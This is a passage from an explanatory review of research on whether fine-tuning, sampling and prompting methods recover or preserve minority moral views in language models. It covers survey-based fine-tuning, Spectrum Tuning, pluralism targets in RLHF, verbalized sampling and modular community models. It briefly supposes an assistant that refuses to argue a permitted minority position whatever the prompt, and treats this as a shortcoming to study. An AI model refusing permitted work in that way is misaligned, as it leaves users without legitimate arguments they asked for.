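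They fine-tuned four base models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters. They then tested the models on the contentious Pew questions that Santurkar's team had assembled, which come from surveys left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances from the real answers, where lower is better.

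| Base model | Pew: best prompt | Pew: fine-tuned | GSS: best prompt | GSS: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

An equal split across the options would give a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the GSS. Resampling the human respondents gives about 0.03, roughly the best a model could achieve. The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance on the Pew questions by 32–46%, but the averages in the table give a reduction of 32–40% on Pew and 34–42% on the GSS.

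Fine-tuning also improved results for groups left out of training. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, yet Llama 2 7B's distance for Americans aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. On average, fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap between the prompted model and the human benchmark for new groups, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. For Orthodox Christians, it closed only 30%.

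A model could improve for every group by learning what Americans in general think. To rule this out, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's answers when the prompt named a different group. With the fine-tuned model, the mismatch was larger when the two groups were less alike, for example when their levels of education were further apart. This pattern, which the original model did not show, means the fine-tuned model was using the group label.

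Hindus and Muslims remained among the groups with the largest distances, about 0.16 for Llama 2 7B. But few of them took part in the surveys, so their real percentages are uncertain, and resampling the respondents alone gives distances of 0.08 to 0.09. Distances exceed this resampling benchmark by about as much for these groups as for liberals.

When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on each group's most common answer, the distance between its predictions and the groups' actual answers to the Pew questions barely improved, from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the percentage of each group that chose each answer reduced it to 0.106. A developer who fine-tunes on majority answers alone will therefore lose most of the benefit, and the model will probably underrepresent minority answers.

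The other experiment started from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. With a prompt, its answers were much further from people's than the base version's were (0.308 against 0.173). After fine-tuning, the two versions were almost equal on the Pew questions (0.109 and 0.106), but the chat version was still further from people on the GSS (0.148 against 0.121). Fine-tuning thus reversed most of the damage from post-training on familiar kinds of question, but some persisted on a new survey.

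### Do the answers fit together?

A model can match the percentage of people who give each answer to every question and still combine opinions in ways that people don't. In most populations, for instance, groups that are more accepting of divorce are also more accepting of abortion. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such links, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives.

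Researchers compared persona prompting of Phi-3 Mini, a small assistant model, with OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the same model. Each version was trained on Reddit posts rather than survey responses. The posts came from a forum where people ask members of one group, such as Germans, questions. For each group, the researchers sampled 500 answers to every question.

OpinionGPT matched the percentages better than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups. Its answers often varied more than real people's, while the personas' answers varied too little. The researchers also averaged each group's answers to every question, calculated the correlation between each pair of questions across the ten groups, and compared these correlations with those from the survey. Persona prompting agreed slightly better with the survey, at 0.158 compared with 0.090 for OpinionGPT. Two random halves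 of the survey data agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, agreement rose to 0.240 for the personas and fell to about zero for OpinionGPT.

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's versions may have diverged because each was trained separately, whereas the personas all come from one model. The test used only one small model and examined only differences between groups. Each answer was sampled separately, so no simulated person answered two questions, and the results can't show whether the model combines views as an individual member would. That question is more interesting for a moral minority, since its members often differ from other people in how they connect one judgment with another.

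### How few examples are enough?

None of these results settles whether fine-tuning retrieved the opinions or taught them. One way to find out is to measure how many examples fine-tuning needs. If a model already represents a view, a few examples should be enough to indicate which view the researcher wants.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure this. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, so the difference has to show up in how the model learns. For each training example, record the model's loss just before it trains on that example. Then subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples, and add up the differences:

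excess description length = Σ (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples).

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, a loss of 1 bit per question, and both are at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. If one drops to 0.2 after only two examples, its total loss above 0.2 is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 bits. If the other improves steadily, its loss averages 0.4 bits above 0.2, for a total of about 40 bits. The second model took in about 25 times as much information to reach the same final loss.

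A few examples can have a large effect because they only have to select among possibilities the model already represents. If there are eight possible outlooks, three well-chosen yes-or-no answers, or three bits, can identify one. *Bits That Count* applied this measure and found that a few bits in a single example can produce a large part of a model's best performance on a latent ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead counted parameters and found that training 10 to 100 chosen at random can recover up to half of the available improvement.

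These studies concern abilities, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a minority moral view. The recognition training by Dierking and colleagues quickly recovered views, but the models could already express those views before the one-sided training. Suh and colleagues found that a quarter of their data produced 72% to 78% of the total gain, but that quarter still included about 800 questions for each of 22 groups, far too many to separate retrieving from teaching. Some of the early gain may also have come from learning the format, such as spreading probability over several letters, a problem that Donoway and colleagues warn about.

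Keeping the model's own weights unchanged also doesn't show whether training retrieved a minority position or taught it. Li and colleagues trained a small component to steer an unchanged model, and that component could have stored information from the survey answers.

Another weakness of using learning speed as a test is that a blanket verdict is easy to teach. A model might learn from two or three examples to write "gravely wrong" whenever meat comes up, without representing anything else about the view.

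### Does the view carry over to new topics?

If a model is fine-tuned on one topic and then answers correctly on another, the second answer must have come from somewhere other than the training examples. Researchers have run this test more than any other, mainly on large groups. For example, none of the SubPOP training surveys had guns as its main topic, but Llama 2 7B's distance on Pew's gun survey still fell from 0.191 to 0.145, a smaller improvement than its average. The model probably learned to use the group label and combined this with what it had already learned about Republicans, Democrats and guns. This works for groups that people write about constantly, but is less likely to work for a small one.

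*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to give archaic names when asked for a bird species. This training gave GPT-4.1 a broad nineteenth-century persona. A list of birds contains almost nothing about the nineteenth century beyond the names themselves, so the rest of the persona must have come from earlier training. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

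This is good evidence that fine-tuning can retrieve an outlook, but not that the outlook is accurate. A model that fills in the rest of a persona may use a stereotype, as prompted models often do. So carry-over is informative only if the researcher knows what members of the group think about the new topic, including where their views differ from what outsiders expect.

### Does the model know the reasons?

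A model's verdicts and reasons can contradict each other. Chalkidis and Brandl found that their fine-tuned models sometimes selected "completely agree" and then generated arguments against the statement, so they read all the justifications and classified them by hand. For the left-wing group, the justifications matched the party's positions closely, but the selected options did not. A test that recorded only the options would have missed much of the model's ability to express that party's positions.

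But these models were trained on speeches full of arguments, so their reasons could have come from the fine-tuning. A better test would train a model on verdicts alone and then ask it to explain them. If it gave the reasons that members of the group give, and not just any reasons for the same conclusion, it must have drawn on its earlier training. Models trained on survey answers would be ideal for this test, but Suh and colleagues only measured the probabilities their models gave to the answer options.

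The recognition training by Dierking and colleagues came closer to testing retrieval, because it supplied no arguments. But a judge model scored the answers given after training only on how strongly they supported the opposing side. None of the fine-tuning studies described here trained a model on a minority's verdicts and then compared the model's reasons with the minority's own.

### What if the model had never read the community's text?

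The most direct test would use two models with the same design and pretraining text, except that one model's text would exclude everything by or about the community. Researchers would fine-tune both on the same examples. If they performed equally well, the fine-tuning must have taught the view, or the models must have inferred it from more common ideas. If the model trained on the full text did better or needed fewer examples, the difference would show how much of the view it already represented.

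Nobody appears to have done this for a moral view. It would be expensive, and removing the text completely would be hard because opponents quote and summarise the views they reject.

Jiang and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by training the GPT-2 design from scratch on tweets. That model scored 90.7%, compared with 97.3% for the pretrained GPT-2, so the tweets alone were enough to produce most of the result. But the model trained from scratch had no other training data, and the researchers think it scored lower because it had less information about the people named. The gap of about two items therefore can't be attributed to partisan views that GPT-2 already represented.

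Models pretrained only on old text provide another partial comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cut-off years from 1875 to 1930. The largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). Underwood and colleagues compared Talkie with modern models by checking whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

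| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing a passage that fits the source |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretrained on text from before 1930 | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Model of the same size, pretrained on web text | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% |

Fine-tuning on 14.6 million tokens brought Qwen close to Talkie at filling in missing text, but left it well behind on passages that depend on a particular writer's perspective. Extensive pretraining may therefore teach a model something that modest fine-tuning does not, although Qwen's smaller size may also explain the gap. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to a period model does not establish what people of the time believed.

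### A single view put through the tests

Suppose an assistant won't argue that killing animals for food is gravely wrong, whatever the prompt. A researcher fine-tunes copies of it on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 short questions about slaughtering cattle and pigs, each with the answer "gravely wrong" and no explanation. For comparison, she trains other copies to say that cooking vegetables is gravely wrong, which is an equally simple verdict but one that hardly anyone holds. The table shows what she might find.

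| Test | Result that suggests retrieving | Result that suggests teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | The model learns the verdict on animals from far fewer examples than the verdict on vegetables. | It learns both at the same rate. |
| New topics | It objects to killing fish but sees no killing to object to in meat grown from cells. | It condemns anything that mentions meat, or nothing beyond cattle and pigs. |
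| Reasons | It writes about animals' suffering or their interest in staying alive, in terms that people with this view would endorse. | It repeats that killing is wrong, or gives reasons to do with health. |
| Missing text | A model pretrained without writing on animal ethics needs many more examples. | That model does equally well with the same examples. |

She could run the first three tests with an ordinary fine-tuning budget, but she would have to pretrain her own model for the fourth. An existing period model wouldn't work, because Henry Salt published *Animals' Rights* in 1892 and other writers had objected to eating meat long before him.

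The topics need care, because people who share the verdict disagree about its consequences. Someone who objects to suffering may accept eggs from well-kept backyard hens, and someone who objects only to killing may accept them if the hens live out their lives. Someone who thinks any use of animals is wrong will refuse the eggs. A model's answers may differ from one vegan's but match another's, so the researcher should check whether its answers and reasons form a position that one person could hold.

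The results could also be mixed. The model might learn the verdict from three examples and write movingly about suffering, yet condemn meat grown from cells. Fine-tuning would then have retrieved a concern for animals that the model already represented, but taught it a rule about meat that few people with that concern would accept.

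## Which methods keep minority positions retrievable?

A developer might want a minority view to appear in some share of an assistant's ordinary answers, or might only want the assistant to state it well when users ask. A method can achieve one of these goals and miss the other. Recognition training, for example, restored the opposing view on request but mostly left the default answers one-sided. *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for more varied sampling, notes that existing ways of diversifying a model's output rarely make that diversity available on demand.

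| Approach | What it mainly changes | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on many different people's answers | Defaults and requests | Anyone who can train the model |
| Penalise departures from a chosen mix of views | Defaults | Anyone who can train the model |
| Ask for several answers at once, with probabilities | Requests | Any user |
| Give the model particular values to weigh | Requests | Any user who knows which values to name |
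| Add small models trained on communities' writing | Either, depending on how the operator combines them | Anyone who has the writing and can train a small model |

### Training on many people's answers

Ordinary post-training gives a model little reason to keep a spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues developed a method called Spectrum Tuning to reverse the losses they had measured in assistants. It starts from a base model and has four steps:

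1. Choose a source that produces many answers, such as one person filling in a survey or repeated draws from an urn.
2. Write a short description of the source, followed by a number of its answers in random order. If an answer responds to a question, put the question before it.
3. Train the model to predict each answer from everything that precedes it. Compute the loss on the answers only, ignoring the description and the questions.
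4. Repeat with other sources, going through the whole collection once.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has seen only the description and perhaps a question, so it does best by spreading its probability as the source does. Suppose that 5% of the people who fit a description give a certain answer, and the model gives that answer a probability of p. The average loss is

−0.05 × log p − 0.95 × log(1 − p),

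which is lowest when p = 0.05. Later answers train the model to adjust its predictions to the particular person.

Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on sources they had kept out of training. Its distributional alignment was better than the base model's in 10 of 21 comparisons, the same in 10 and worse in 1. The table averages results over three model families. Its last column gives results for a variant that started from the developer's assistant instead of the base model.

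| Measure | Base model | Assistant | Spectrum Tuning from base | Spectrum Tuning from assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the real distribution (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

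The method worked almost as well on assistants as on base models, so the damage from ordinary post-training seems largely reversible. But the assistants may not have kept the missing answers, because they could have learned them from the 38,800 training sequences. Like the earlier comparisons of whole distributions, these measures provide little information about rare views. A method can also produce too much variation, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats as a fault to correct.

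Spectrum Tuning produces a weaker general assistant. On standard tests of ability, the resulting models did about as well as base models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues say the two aims may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each. This matters little to someone simulating a survey, but a company would probably have to run such a model alongside its main assistant.

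### Setting the mix of views in advance

Spectrum Tuning takes its mix of views from data. Dierking and colleagues propose a training objective that lets the developer choose the mix directly. The developer sets a pluralism target, which gives the share of answers that should express each perspective, and training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new ‖ old) − (1/η) × KL(mix ‖ target).

The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective. In the third, "mix" is the share of the model's answers that currently expresses each perspective, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty for departing from the target. The solution for each perspective is

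new share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a, where a = β / (β + η).

The table shows how often the view from the earlier example appears after training if the developer sets its target at 20%. The view starts at 30% of answers and earns 1 point less reward than the alternative.

| β | Ordinary RLHF | With target, η = 1 | With target, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 16.6% | 19.3% |
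| 5 | 0.3% | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| 20 | Below 0.0001% | 9.0% | 18.5% |

With the penalty at η = 1, the view's share levels off at about 8.4% as β grows.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the target changes only how often each perspective appears, leaving the relative probabilities of answers within a perspective as ordinary RLHF would have set them. This keeps the benefits of reward training, such as clearer writing, but also any distortion. If the reward model scores a heavily hedged version of the case against killing animals above other versions, the target will make the hedged version more common.

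Measuring the mix of answers for a single prompt would take many samples, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools answers across prompts. One language-model judge identifies questions that bear on a disagreement, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Answers earn extra reward when their position is rarer than the target and lose some when it is more common.

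Two preliminary tests on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B each rewarded one side of one cultural value and set an evenly divided target for another. In the first, the model's default probability of favouring achievement and material success rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on attitudes to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. That divergence fell mainly because the target gave neutral answers no weight, and their share dropped from 24% to 14%. Whether this change represents people better depends on how many of them are neutral.

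Pooling also lets a model meet the target while answering every question one-sidedly, as long as different questions fall on different sides. For example, it might always condemn killing horses and never condemn killing cattle. For now, this is a method for controlling defaults, since neither test measured steerability and the researchers note that their mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

### Should a view held by 2% get 2% of the answers?

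Dierking and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose the target. Public opinion is the obvious source and the right one for simulating a survey, but it is harder to defend for an assistant that gives moral advice.

One difficulty is that two people with the same question could get opposite advice by chance, for example if the assistant condemned eating meat in 2% of its answers. Dierking and colleagues prefer a pooled target partly because they don't think a model should change its stance each time someone repeats a request. But with pooling, the choice of which questions get the minority answer is arbitrary instead.

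A proportional share also does little to expose people to dissent. Someone who asked ten questions on the subject would have only an 18% chance of seeing a view that appeared in 2% of answers. Mill's reasons for hearing dissent don't depend on how many people hold it. A target based on the Supreme Court's vote in Plessy v. Ferguson (1896) would have given Harlan's view one answer in eight, whether or not he was right. Likewise, the fact that some percentage of people hold a cruel opinion is not a reason for an assistant to include it in that share of its advice.

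The developer must also choose a population, although an assistant has users in many countries. Before setting any shares, someone has to list the perspectives. A view missing from the list gets no protection, and views that few people hold are the most likely to be missing.

It therefore seems better for a general assistant to reliably present minority views when asked, and to mention them when surveying a debate. Neither requires deciding what percentage a view deserves, although someone still has to decide which views to include in the survey.

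### Copying people's variety copies their faults

A developer could avoid choosing shares by training a model to imitate a varied set of human answers. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tried this with personal advice in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They sorted replies into five types. Supportive, challenging and practical replies were constructive. The other two types were comfort that enables bad choices, a failed version of support, and cynical criticism, a failed version of challenge.

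Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, 46.2% of the human replies were supportive. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91.3% and 99.8%. Post-training seems to cause at least part of this gap. In the Olmo 3 7B family, the supportive share rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.0% in the final assistant.

Training the Olmo assistant on human replies made its replies as varied as human ones, but much of the new variety was bad. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the retrained models' replies were cynical. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience giving advice ranked each retrained model above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time.

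A two-stage method did better than imitation. The researchers first had the assistant write several replies to each situation, some guided by a rationale reconstructed from the human reply, and trained it on the one whose approach was closest to the human's. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the advice. The resulting model challenged people in 51.0% of the cases where a judge model rated a challenge as warranted, nearly as often as the imitating models. It challenged them without good reason in 6.4% of the other cases, compared with 11.5% to 14.5% for the imitating models.

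In a second study, 159 raters liked this model's replies about as much as the original assistant's and more often expected them to help in the longer term. They also rated the replies 0.21 points more harmful on a seven-point scale, whereas the judge models had predicted less harm.

These are differences in how to give advice, so the results don't show that the method would preserve minority moral views. But they suggest that a developer should separate a reply's stance from its quality, since imitation changes both. They also add to the evidence that models can represent more than they express. A probe on the assistant's activations identified 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but only 5% of the assistant's replies in those situations offered one. Part of the probe's success probably came from simple features of the wording, because a probe that used only the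 input embeddings did nearly as well overall.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can change the prompt even though they can't change how a company trains its model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for a set of answers instead of one, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities".

Their argument starts with the people who compare answers for preference training. Zhang and colleagues found that when two answers were equally correct, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model considered more probable. If the reward includes a bonus of t times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, then among equally good answers, training produces

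new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + tβ).

A view that starts at 20% falls to 5.9% with an exponent of 2 and to 1.5% with an exponent of 3. So a rare view can become rarer even if no rater objects to it, because raters find familiar text easier to like.

Asking a model for one answer tends to produce the most typical one, while asking for a distribution should produce a typical distribution, which contains several answers. This approach uses the gap that Jang and colleagues found between the percentages GPT-4o states and the answers it gives when asked repeatedly.

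In creative writing, the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as a direct request on a measure of diversity and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied results.

Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list. According to the figures in *Verbalized Sampling*, a plain request for several answers produced about 60% to 90% of the gain, depending on whether the model was writing stories, poems or jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no added benefit from asking for probabilities as well. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them when asked only for up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

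The probabilities themselves are not very reliable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* cites earlier evidence that language models are poorly calibrated with numbers. If a model assigns 0.03 to the view that killing animals is wrong, a user can't infer from that number how many people hold the view.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test minority moral views. A list of five answers may well include one, and the user can then ask the model to argue for it. But the method helps only people who think to ask for a list, and the five answers can still express the same opinion in different words. Another option is to vary the language in which a model reasons. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this broadened the range of values in the outputs.

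### Prompting with values instead of identities

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) studied real moral disagreements in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, along with 51,776 human judgments on whether the person's behaviour was acceptable and the reasons people gave. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each dilemma to make it harder for models to rely on memorised posts.

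They then asked models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given. The best baseline, which drew its answers from ten models, differed from people by an average of 22 percentage points in the share who found the behaviour acceptable. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap was about 30 points. The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

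Dynamic Moral Profiling tries to close this gap with prompts alone. The researchers sorted the values in the human and model explanations into 60 types and estimated how often people invoke each one in dilemmas on a given topic. For each judgment, they drew a few values at random according to these frequencies, gave each a weight, and told the model to judge the dilemma using that profile. One profile might stress honesty and family duty, and another independence.

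The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divisive dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 points to 11. The ten most common values now made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, still well above the human figure.

The profiles didn't contain the human verdicts, so the models had to infer them from each set of values. This is good evidence that a prompt can bring out moral judgments that models rarely give by default. Personas based on age and gender did worse than the best models with no persona, and profiles based on the few broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory were no better than the baselines. A user who wants a minority position may therefore get better results by naming the specific considerations behind it than by naming a group.

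However, the method draws each value separately from a frequency table, so a profile may contain a combination of values that no one person holds. It also seldom draws rare values, so a user who wants the case against killing animals would have to choose the values herself, and a few words such as "compassion" and "life" leave much of that position unstated. The reference data come from one English-speaking forum, so the method matches that forum's mix of values.

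Russo and colleagues also tried merging several profiles into a single answer. In a study, 100 participants rated these answers as more pluralistic than the baseline's and preferred them in 51.6% of comparisons. Merging avoids the lottery problem because everyone who asks gets the same range of considerations.

### Adding models trained on a community's writing

All the prompting methods depend on what the main model can still express. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) use smaller models to supply the missing views. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different communities' writing, by default news and social media from the left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the user's question. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, choose the one that best fits a perspective the user has named, or give a separate set of answer probabilities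 after reading each comment. The system averages these probabilities using a weight for each community.

The same small model can therefore influence the default answer or the answer a user gets by asking for its perspective. Suppose a small model trained on animal-rights writing has a weight of 2%. The large model gives "gravely wrong" a probability of 90% after reading that model's comment and 1% after reading any other comment. The weighted average is 2.8%, so the view stays rare by default. When a user asks for the animal-rights perspective, the probability is 90%.

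On US survey questions, the system raised the accuracy of the Llama 2 13B assistant at predicting a group's most common answer from 44.8% to 50.8%, and ChatGPT's from 53.1% to 56.4%. These gains are modest, and accuracy on this measure doesn't show whether the system represents dissenters within a group. Adding a model trained on descriptions of Asian or African cultures brought answers for countries in those regions somewhat closer to survey results, without worsening results for other countries.

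An operator can thus add a missing community without retraining the large model. But the large model still writes the final answer, and its summaries reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments. If it tends to soften a view, it may do so here too. The method also needs a body of writing by the community, which the smallest minorities may not have.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that hateful communities could use their system to gain better representation. The same concern applies to any method that makes a model easier to steer. Spectrum Tuning fits a model to whatever the description and examples indicate, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies can offer such models while keeping their safety constraints. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for several answers did not make models less safe, but refusing dangerous requests is only part of the problem.

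Some harms are easy to separate from moral opinions. An assistant can argue that killing animals is gravely wrong and still refuse to explain how to sabotage a slaughterhouse. It is harder to handle a view that is itself a threat to people, such as the claim that an ethnic group deserves fewer rights. An operator can leave out a community model or give a view no weight in a target, though a low default share won't stop a user from requesting it. The operator can't exclude a view for being rare, because that would exclude the positions these methods are meant to preserve. The operator has to judge what each view says and what people are likely to do with it. Feng and colleagues address this only by saying that operators should not use community models built for malicious purposes.
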